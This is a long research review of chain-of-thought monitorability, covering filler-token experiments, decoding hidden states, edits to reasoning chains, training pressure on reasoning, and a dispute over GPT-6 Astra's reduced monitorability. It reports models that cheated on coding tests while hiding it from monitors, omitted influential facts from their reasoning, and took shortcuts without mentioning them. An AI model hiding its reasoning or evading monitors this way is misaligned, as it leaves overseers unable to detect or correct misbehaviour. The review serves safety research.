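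No single position was enough to close the gap, but the order of the filler mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as animal names alone. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

Baherwani and colleagues' most puzzling result comes from a different task, four-digit multiplication. With no solved examples in the prompt, using a count as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. In another run, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with ordinary filler and to 48.8% with blocked filler.

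Blocked filler can't hold a partial product or anything else about the numbers being multiplied. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain may instead come from changes in how attention is distributed or from the shift in position. The filler might also act as a cue.

Other blocking tests gave no consistent pattern. The same unblocked setup scored from 47.2% to 50.8% in different runs, so effects of one or two points mean little.

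### Does extra computation explain the gains?

Computation at the filler positions is the best available explanation for why filler helps DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question, where it can't attend to the question, didn't help these models. Transplanting DeepSeek V3's filler hidden states from one question to another had an effect, so those states must depend on the question, unlike the hidden states of Qwen's blocked filler. The evidence is strongest on the equations, where filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy and the hidden states at the dots contained values that appear nowhere in the prompt.

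The term "extra computation" may be misleading. The filler dots seem to spread the model's usual single pass over more positions, and the results don't show a new method or a longer chain of steps.

Filler can raise Qwen3-235B's accuracy without hidden reasoning, so a gain from filler is not enough to establish it. The Qwen result also weakens the case for hidden reasoning in closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which rests largely on the finding that filler helps after the question but not before it. Filler after the question is also next to the answer, and in Qwen that placement brought some benefit even when the filler was blocked from accessing the question. Opus 4.5's gains were larger and more consistent than Qwen's, so they may well have a different cause, but only Anthropic could run the same blocking test on it.

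The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and mostly different tasks. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, while Brauer and colleagues transplanted filler between questions, and neither study ran the other's test. Running both tests on one model would show how much of its gain from filler depends on computation at the filler positions.

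### Earlier decoding of the 3SUM dots

In the first attempt to decode filler, *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) trained a four-layer model like that of Pfau and colleagues on 3SUM problems with lists of seven tuples. The logit lens showed digits from the intermediate steps in the first two layers. The filler dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated in the fourth, where the digits often ranked second.

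Bharadwaj then changed the decoding so that whenever a dot was the most likely token, the program chose the most likely token that wasn't a dot. The output then showed readable intermediate steps, and the model's answers stayed as accurate as before. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the reasoning in its lower layers and replaces it with dots in the final layers.

A simpler explanation is that the recovered text is new working rather than a record of what happened at the dots. Half of the training examples contained written steps, so once the program forces the first digit, the model may just continue in the format it learned from those examples.

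The dots also probably did little in this model. The written steps each depended on earlier results, and Pfau and colleagues found that training on such steps almost never taught a model to use dots. Bharadwaj did not train a comparison model that answered immediately, and a list of seven tuples may be short enough to solve without filler. Brauer and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the benefit of filler first and never replacing the dots with other tokens.

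### Models that reason in hidden states by design

Models such as Coconut feed hidden states back in as input instead of writing tokens. This lets them do many steps in sequence without producing text, so their computation might be harder to interpret than computation over filler tokens such as dots.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested Coconut and a similar method called CODI on two small base models, GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with a billion parameters. Each model had six hidden steps before its answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with all six steps removed. On school maths problems, the models needed at least some of the steps.

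In one of those problems, Carmen solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The logit lens showed 30, then 40, then 70 in the hidden steps, which are the two products and their total. Across the four models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a full set of expected steps in 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones. They found steps from unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time. They counted numbers from the question as found. When they didn't, the rates for three of the four models fell to 8–17%, because the hidden steps contained the results but rarely the numbers used to calculate them.

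They also looked for reasoning without knowing the expected steps. Their program proposes a calculation that would produce the number in a hidden step, then changes one number in the question and checks whether the hidden step changes as predicted. For example, if Carmen solved four crosswords, the 30 should become 40. When every step had to pass all three tests, the program found a complete chain for 67% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 Small. The results for Coconut on the larger Llama model were up to 49 points lower.

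Coconut and CODI learned from examples with written steps, which may be why their hidden steps are readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned hidden reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to decode. They also found only a correlation, since they didn't test whether the answers depended on the steps.

Ordinary transformers don't always compute in readable steps either. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined models doing a chain of arithmetic without writing out the steps. A three-layer model showed a clear sequence of intermediate values, while a five-layer model showed almost none, though training gave neither model an incentive to hide them.

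### How far inspection can replace reading

At its best, the decoding method recovers most of the hidden values at the dots, but the tests were favourable because those values were numbers, elements and cities, which all have names in the vocabulary. The logit lens can't show anything that doesn't map onto a token, such as a probability distribution or a calculation in the attention pattern. A plan or an intention to deceive might show up through related words, but Brauer and colleagues didn't test this.

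A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that it sometimes would. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state would affect the model's present and later output, averaged over a thousand varied prompts. The lens corrects for differences in how layers represent the same concept, so it can read lower layers than the logit lens can.

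In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in its hidden states. In a model prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words would be more useful to a safety team than the numbers in a sum, even if they don't describe a plan.

The Jacobian lens also cannot read most of what the model represents. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Brauer and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens did no better than the logit lens on DeepSeek V3's sums.

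All these methods need the model's hidden states. A developer can record them for its own models, but a customer or outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot. Hidden states also take up far more space than text. Brauer and colleagues stored about 50 megabytes for a single short question. Their method works best with many similar questions because it subtracts the average across them. Without that step, recovery on one set of sums fell from 82% to 74%.

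None of these filler experiments gave a model an incentive to evade decoding. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 learned to store numbers in a readable form because nothing in their training discouraged it. If a developer trained a model against a decoder, the model could learn to store the same information in a form the decoder can't read. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a better decoder could read that form.

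## How much of an ordinary chain of thought does its work as text

Without looking inside the model, researchers can test whether ordinary written reasoning helps through its content or only through the extra computation its tokens allow. They edit the text, and if the model's answer changes, the model was relying on that text in some way.

### Four ways to edit the reasoning

The standard edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one of its questions, 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It wrote 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072 and picked 7.2% from the five options.

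A researcher can cut a chain of thought off partway and ask for the answer, or insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one example, the mistake was writing 20% instead of 24%. The model then arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The researcher can also have another model that hasn't seen the question reword the text, or replace the text with dots or something unrelated.

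| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The model didn't need the rest | The model needed the rest, for its content or for the room |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the step or corrected it | Later steps read the content |
| Reword the text | The exact wording didn't matter | The wording carried hidden information, or rewording lost some of the meaning |
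| Replace it with dots or unrelated text | The model could already answer, or needed only the room | The content mattered, or the odd text confused the model |

Lanham and colleagues made these edits to the reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. Inserted mistakes changed about half of the algebra answers, averaged over where the mistake fell, but only 7% of the answers on the easiest science test. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and dots didn't improve it. So when this model relied on its text, it seems to have relied on the meaning.

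Relying on the text didn't always improve the answers. The model relied on its text more on a test of logical reasoning than on any other test except algebra, yet writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy on that test by only one point.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment on addition, models relied less on the text when the sums were easier. Whether a chain of thought is necessary therefore depends on both the model and the problem, so a stronger model may not need one for the types of question that require it today.

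These chains averaged only four sentences, and the models came before the kind of training that produces today's long reasoning.

### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

Some researchers now use the dots test to score whether reasoning is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. A single "..." adds almost no room for extra computation, so this mainly tests whether the model could have answered without the chain. Such a model may still have used the chain, just as someone who knows 12 × 11 by heart may still work it out on paper.

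*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used a finer test to find which passages in a long chain affect the answer. The researchers took chains that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had written for graduate-level science questions. They had the model continue each chain many times from each of several points, and measured how often it reached the chain's original answer. They called a passage consequential if adding it changed the probability of that answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 42% of the chains contained a consequential passage.

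The result shows that in the other 58% of chains, no single passage decided the answer, but those chains may still have contributed to it. The model could keep reasoning after each cut and write the missing step again, so a step it almost always writes next would look inconsequential even if the answer depended on it. Confidence can also build gradually over a long chain, with no single passage adding ten points.

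### Training on reasoning about the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs meaningful text to learn a task, which editing a finished chain can't show. It did this by training models on reasoning unrelated to the problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solved each maze and recorded every square it considered, along with the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. This record, or trace, served as the chain of thought.

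The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group of models saw only the mazes and their solutions, a second also saw the correct traces, and a third saw the correct solutions with traces from other mazes. The researchers later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes with traces written in English.

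| Training examples | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

In the small models, wrong traces helped about as much as correct ones. These models wrote a trace before each solution, and a program that checked the traces against the rules of A* found none valid. On a second family of mazes, with loops and open areas, models trained on wrong traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces.

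Since the wrong traces came from unrelated mazes, training gave the model no reason to store intermediate results in them. They may have helped by giving the model thousands of extra positions to compute at, which would be computational use. But they still show which squares are next to each other, so they may also have taught the model how the grid works. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The model also writes its path one move at a time, so it can do some work in sequence even if the trace is useless.

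Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment, they varied the share of training mazes that had wrong traces. Accuracy fell at first as that share grew, then recovered as nearly all the traces became wrong.

The Qwen3-8B results are a better guide to large language models, and they don't show the same effect. Wrong traces brought no gain over training on solutions alone, while correct traces raised accuracy on the long-corridor mazes by 21 percentage points. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on wrong traces did far better than the original Qwen3-8B, which solved about 1% of the familiar mazes, but training on solutions alone produced the same improvement.

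*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, extends the argument to large reasoning models. It argues that because even models trained on correct traces sometimes write invalid ones, there is little reason to expect valid reasoning from further training that rewards only the final answer. This is a fair warning against taking the text at face value. But the small maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were not trained on human sentences, while a large language model starts with knowledge of how people use words. The maze results show that text resembling reasoning can improve a model's answers without its content mattering, but not that ordinary reasoning works this way.

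### Answers that the model has before it writes them

Large models write some of their chain of thought after they have effectively settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's hidden states, stopped the model and made it answer, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated an answer. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mainly tests general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions.

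On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate near the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify the answer from the text. For example, when R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence was at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 such chains.

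On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To compare the two tests, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose during the reasoning. A difference of zero between the two rates would mean new text improved both predictions equally.

| Model | Difference on MMLU | Difference on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
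| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's reasoning therefore looks much more necessary on the hard questions than on the easy ones. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, which still shows a sizeable gap on GPQA-Diamond.

The text after an early answer can still be useful, because the model may be checking its work. On a question about Python, R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2. After reasoning about the difference between versions, it switched to the answer for Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Phrases that signal reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared less than half as often in the chains where the probe was confident throughout. A phrase such as "wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty, but models also write such phrases when their answer never changes.

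Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence would have saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the accuracy. On the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence would have saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy, so much of the text added little to accuracy there too.

Early answers may occur mainly in large models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar test that found no early answer in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The probe in that test read only a 64-token window, so it may have missed one. But Boppana and colleagues also found that in smaller models, the answer was harder to predict at the start. This fits the earlier finding that larger models rely less on their written reasoning.

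### Skipping the thinking section

Reasoning models usually write a long exploratory section, which developers call thinking, followed by a shorter step-by-step solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) replaced the thinking section with a single sentence stating that the model had finished thinking. The 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on R1's outputs, then went straight to the solution.

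On a set of American competition maths problems, with a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking section and 28.9% with it. The low limit favours skipping the section, because a model that reaches the limit while still in that section has to answer immediately. With about 3,500 tokens, the model did better with the section on a single attempt, but better without it when it had two or more attempts.

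The model still wrote out a solution, and could do many steps in sequence while writing it. So the result shows that much of the exploratory text is unnecessary, especially when tokens are limited, but not that the model can solve these problems without writing. On two collections of formal proofs, skipping the exploratory section gave similar results with less than a third of the tokens.

### Text that justifies an answer and text that produces it

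Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished between two roles for a chain of thought. The text may rationalise an answer the model has already computed internally, or the model may need the text to compute the answer. The model needs the text if a question takes more sequential steps than the network can do in one pass. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues argue that text the model needs can be monitored, and in their experiments monitors caught nearly everything.

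This distinction explains why R1's text lagged behind its probe on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond. However, Bürger and colleagues show that text can be necessary for an answer yet omit something that influenced the answer. They divide necessity into levels, using the example of a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor checks whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
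|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert lab values in writing, but can take age into account at the end, in one pass |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | Age subtly influences many of the written steps |
| 3 | Processing that factor over many steps in a row | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies |

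Researchers tested Qwen3-8B on cases of real thyroid patients, with ten possible diagnoses. To make sure the model needed the written reasoning, they used only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact at a time and had the model write at least a thousand new chains of thought. If, for example, the model is right in 50% of chains when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then at least ten of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that fact.

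In the actual experiment, this minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine". The written reasoning almost never used either. A model could not have passed this test just by reciting every fact in the record, because the judge counted a fact only if the reasoning used it.

To test whether the influence entered after the reasoning was complete, Bürger and colleagues let the model write its reasoning without the fact, then revealed the fact once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the other field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the writing of the chain, even though the text didn't mention the fact. How it did so is unknown.

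These were small influences on harmless decisions, in models with at most 31 billion parameters. Planning to sabotage a company's servers would probably take more sustained processing than taking a patient's sex into account. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to appear in the text if processing it takes enough consecutive steps, but they haven't tested this. Their results weaken the inference that a chain of thought contains everything that mattered because the model needed to write it.

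### Training can make the text less informative

How much of the reasoning works as text depends on training, which changes both what a model needs to write and what it does write. Gradually deleting reasoning steps during training can teach a model to do without some of them altogether. Rewarding shorter reasoning can have a milder effect. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with less text, its chains on the science questions shrank from an average of 71 sentences to 24. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell only from 3.79 to 3.48, which suggests that much of the original text was dispensable.

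Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also weaken the connection between its text and its solution. In the maze models trained on correct traces, reinforcement learning on the family of mazes with open areas raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. On the other family, valid traces became slightly more common.

Applying training pressure directly to the written reasoning is riskier. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an estimate of its effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined an existing small training run, not part of any production model, for reward hacking, which means using shortcuts to earn a reward without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of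 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the other run. Under that pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but it evidently didn't need to write about the others to take them. It had been mentioning those out of habit, and training removed part of that habit.

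### Training can also make it more informative

Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps predict its output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain i is

r<sub>i</sub> = (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|) [log P(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>i</sub>) − log((1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> P(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>k</sub>))],

where x is the prompt, z<sub>i</sub> is the chain, o<sub>i</sub> is its output, |o<sub>i</sub>| is the output's length in tokens and n is the number of chains. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.4 on average across all the chains. The reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the chain makes no difference to the output, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero.

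The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no direct practice at fooling one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) had earlier combined this kind of reward with rewards for doing the task and for satisfying a monitor.

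For the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, the reward recovered 56% of the lost rating on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% of the lost rating on a broad test of knowledge and 24% on competition maths.

A harder case was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that earlier training had taught to cheat on coding problems and hide it from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the new reward, the model cheated on 27% of problems instead of 86%, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating. Cheating fell mostly because the model wrote different reasoning that led to honest solutions, rather than because it confessed to the same behaviour.

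The reward measures whether the text predicts the output for the model itself, not whether a person can read it. Meaningless symbols can also predict the output, as with the invented tokens whose order affected a model's answers. The penalty for changing what a chain leads to makes a new code harder to develop but doesn't rule one out.

The reward also didn't clearly make each sentence matter more. When Anwar and colleagues applied it to the original GPT-OSS-120B, the average chain grew from 71 sentences to as many as 115. The share of chains with at least one consequential passage rose from 42% to 46%, within the margin of error, and these passages became slightly less frequent within the text.

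## What tests of frontier models show about unwritten reasoning

Rewards for informative reasoning can only improve the reasoning that a model writes down. Pachocki says monitoring has a similar limit, because reading a chain of thought lets OpenAI check the extra ability that comes from written reasoning, but nothing in particular leads a model to write out what it can do without writing. So the more a model can do in a single pass, the less a monitor can learn from its text. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried to measure this single-pass ability, and AISI found a very large jump in 2026.

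### Better prediction brings better single passes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture and later training affect two measurable properties of a model: how well it does without written reasoning (no-CoT capability) and how well it can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning (controllability). No-CoT capability rose as the base model's perplexity fell, and some architectural changes also raised it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

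The base model is the network after pretraining, before developers turn it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the actual token at position i, its perplexity over N tokens is (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>. If the probabilities for four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

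Models with lower perplexity may reason better without writing out steps because, in pretraining, a model can't write notes to itself before it predicts the next word. If a web page contains "352 − 256 = 96", a model that can do the subtraction in its hidden states will give "96" a higher probability than one that can't. So training that lowers perplexity also rewards computation within a forward pass. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have seen more text, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these factors matters.

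*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) also finds that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. It argues that lower perplexity therefore makes models harder to monitor, which is a problem for developers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. The post adds that architectural changes such as looping, which OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, can further increase what models can do in a single pass.

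OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may still do so, as DeepSeek-R1 did on easy questions, and its actions may also reveal what it is doing. Single-pass ability roughly limits how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but it doesn't measure how much the model actually leaves out. Even so, OpenAI concludes from the two measures together that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

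A model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT) also overlaps with its ability to answer without one. In a test described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Two earlier models given the same instruction wrote down a guess at the answer. Astra's text helped at most as filler, and it may not have helped at all, since a model might recall a single fact at once. A model that doesn't need its text to reach the answer can write about something else. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long essay on the model's release, quotes Korbak, then at OpenAI, as saying that controllability and no-CoT capability were strongly correlated across a few generations of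 models.

### Measuring single-pass ability in minutes

A fixed set of problems stops being a useful measure once models solve nearly all of them, as GPT-5.5 did with arithmetic. A time horizon avoids this by describing a model's ability in terms of how long problems take people. Suppose a model that must answer without writing out any reasoning solves 90% of the problems that take a person one minute, half of those that take four minutes and 10% of those that take half an hour. Its time horizon at 50% reliability is four minutes.

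AISI measured unwritten reasoning on maths competition problems before Astra's release. The results are expressed as estimated times for students who are strong at competition maths. According to the system card, OpenAI received a figure of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI published a broader report in December. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about that report, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six for the models tested before it.

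Astra's horizon is roughly seven to nine times as long by either comparison. Redwood Research had estimated that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning doubles about every year. At that rate, an increase of this size would take about three years.

Astra's 40-minute horizon in competition maths refers to how long a student takes to solve a problem, and a model doesn't need to follow the student's steps. Students spend some of that time writing, checking and making false starts, while a model may test several approaches in parallel or recognise a type of problem it has seen many times. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that Astra could plan a 40-minute act of sabotage without writing anything. Competition problems have short answers and reuse familiar techniques, and planning in an unfamiliar computer system may not allow equivalent shortcuts.

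Astra may also have seen some of the answers in training. AISI warned in September that such contamination could have inflated the model's result, and that AISI had only limited time for testing. Memorised answers are a particular problem for this kind of test because a model can recall them without reasoning. Greenblatt had rejected well-known competition problems for this reason. One way to check is to see whether Astra's accuracy falls as problems get harder, as it should if the model is solving them.

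AISI tracks several properties of models, including single-pass ability. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's account of the results, recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

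AISI's September tests found that Astra's written reasoning had become more compressed. People could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear and showed early signs of becoming harder to read later in long tasks. Compression shortens text but leaves the reasoning in it, so a short chain of thought is weaker evidence of unwritten reasoning than a correct answer with no chain of thought.

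### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tested what a monitor could learn from the reasoning Astra does write. Astra does a task, and the monitor, a second model, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or which theorem it used. The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. In some tests the monitor sees only the reasoning, in others only the actions and final answers, and in the rest everything.

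Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence, including more that are empty or nearly empty. It concludes that Astra has less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had given this tendency and need as the two reasons to expect written reasoning to expose misbehaviour.

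Much of the difference in scores between the two models disappeared when Astra wrote at length. In three of the tests, including one with coding tasks that are impossible to do honestly, the models scored about the same when OpenAI compared long reasoning chains of equal length. In two others, Astra still scored lower. On health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. More text doesn't help in such cases. Similarly, Qwen3-8B's reasoning about thyroid patients was necessary but left out facts that had affected the diagnosis.

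Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra more often acknowledged in its answers the information that had influenced them. Monitors that also saw the reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so what they could learn from Astra's actions didn't make up for what was missing from its reasoning.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

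At the start of September 2026, days before the system card came out, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the article, which relied on a person with knowledge of the model's development. According to the article, the technique would make less of the thinking in Astra and similar models visible, but this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. The method can make models considerably more efficient, which gives other companies a reason to adopt it (Fortune, 2026).

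In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) warned that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Gizmodo reported. Greenblatt had just led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt thought the amount of looping in Astra was probably limited, and worried mainly about what would happen if OpenAI scaled it up until the model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states.

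Pachocki replied within hours that the reporting was "confused", and that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a computation graph whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Some critics then revised their views. Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, called the reply great news because it implied only a minor increase in opaque serial depth. Another commentator had argued from the start that modest looping is much like adding layers, and would be alarming only if Astra did roughly 100 passes' worth of computation before each token.

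| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Source | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information, citing one person | Pachocki didn't deny it or give details, according to Gizmodo |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Stated publicly, without a figure for either model |
| It is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | System card | Confirmed, with test results |
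| Looping caused much of the decline | Some critics | Staff attribute it to a jump in intelligence |
| It reasons mostly in hidden states | Some early reactions | Staff called this false |

*Astra is hard to monitor* treats a small amount of looping as something OpenAI has acknowledged, but Pachocki's reply doesn't mention looping at all.

Feeding hidden states back in at every token would far exceed the factor-of-two limit, assuming Pachocki's "computation graph" covers all the computation between readable tokens. But a model with as many layers as GPT-4 could run each layer twice and stay within the limit, as could a model with twice as many layers and no looping. Redwood Research projects that ordinary scaling will double depth every three to four years, which would also take models from GPT-4's depth in 2023 to about twice that in 2026. Astra's depth may therefore be unremarkable even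 if The Information was right about how OpenAI achieved it. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-4 or Astra.

The remaining disagreement is about why single-pass ability rose so much. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress should have given Astra a time horizon of about five to nine minutes, and argues that something else must explain the rise to 30 minutes. Possible explanations include looping, changes in the training data, accidental training pressure on the written reasoning, and contamination of the test. The estimate is the essay's own extrapolation from a few models, so it is better evidence that the jump was unusual than of what caused it.

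Depth doesn't settle the matter either. A small increase in depth could have a large effect if many problems need just a few more steps than earlier models could do. A model could also do more with the same depth if training taught each layer to do more useful work. OpenAI's November study found that both perplexity and some architectural changes affect capability without chain of thought, which supports part of each side's case. The critics' explanation is therefore possible, but the study doesn't show that looping had much effect in Astra.

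If OpenAI is right, the problem is harder to solve, because a company can stop looping its layers but can't easily stop making better base models. Besides improved pretraining, Pachocki says that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that their reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, so the mixing makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.

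### Single passes, filler and looping compared

So far, improvements in ordinary single passes have let models do far more reasoning without writing it out than filler has. Greenblatt's tests suggest that filler lets capable models handle problems that take people about 1.3 times as long, while Astra's time horizon is about seven to nine times that of earlier models. This comparison is rough because the tests used different models and different estimates of how long problems take people. Still, the two effects would be similar in size only if contamination accounted for nearly all of Astra's gain.

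A monitor can see filler tokens such as dots and flag them, but an improvement in what a model can compute in a single forward pass leaves no sign in the transcript. That improvement also applies to every token the model writes, so even a model that reasons in words can compute more between words without filler.

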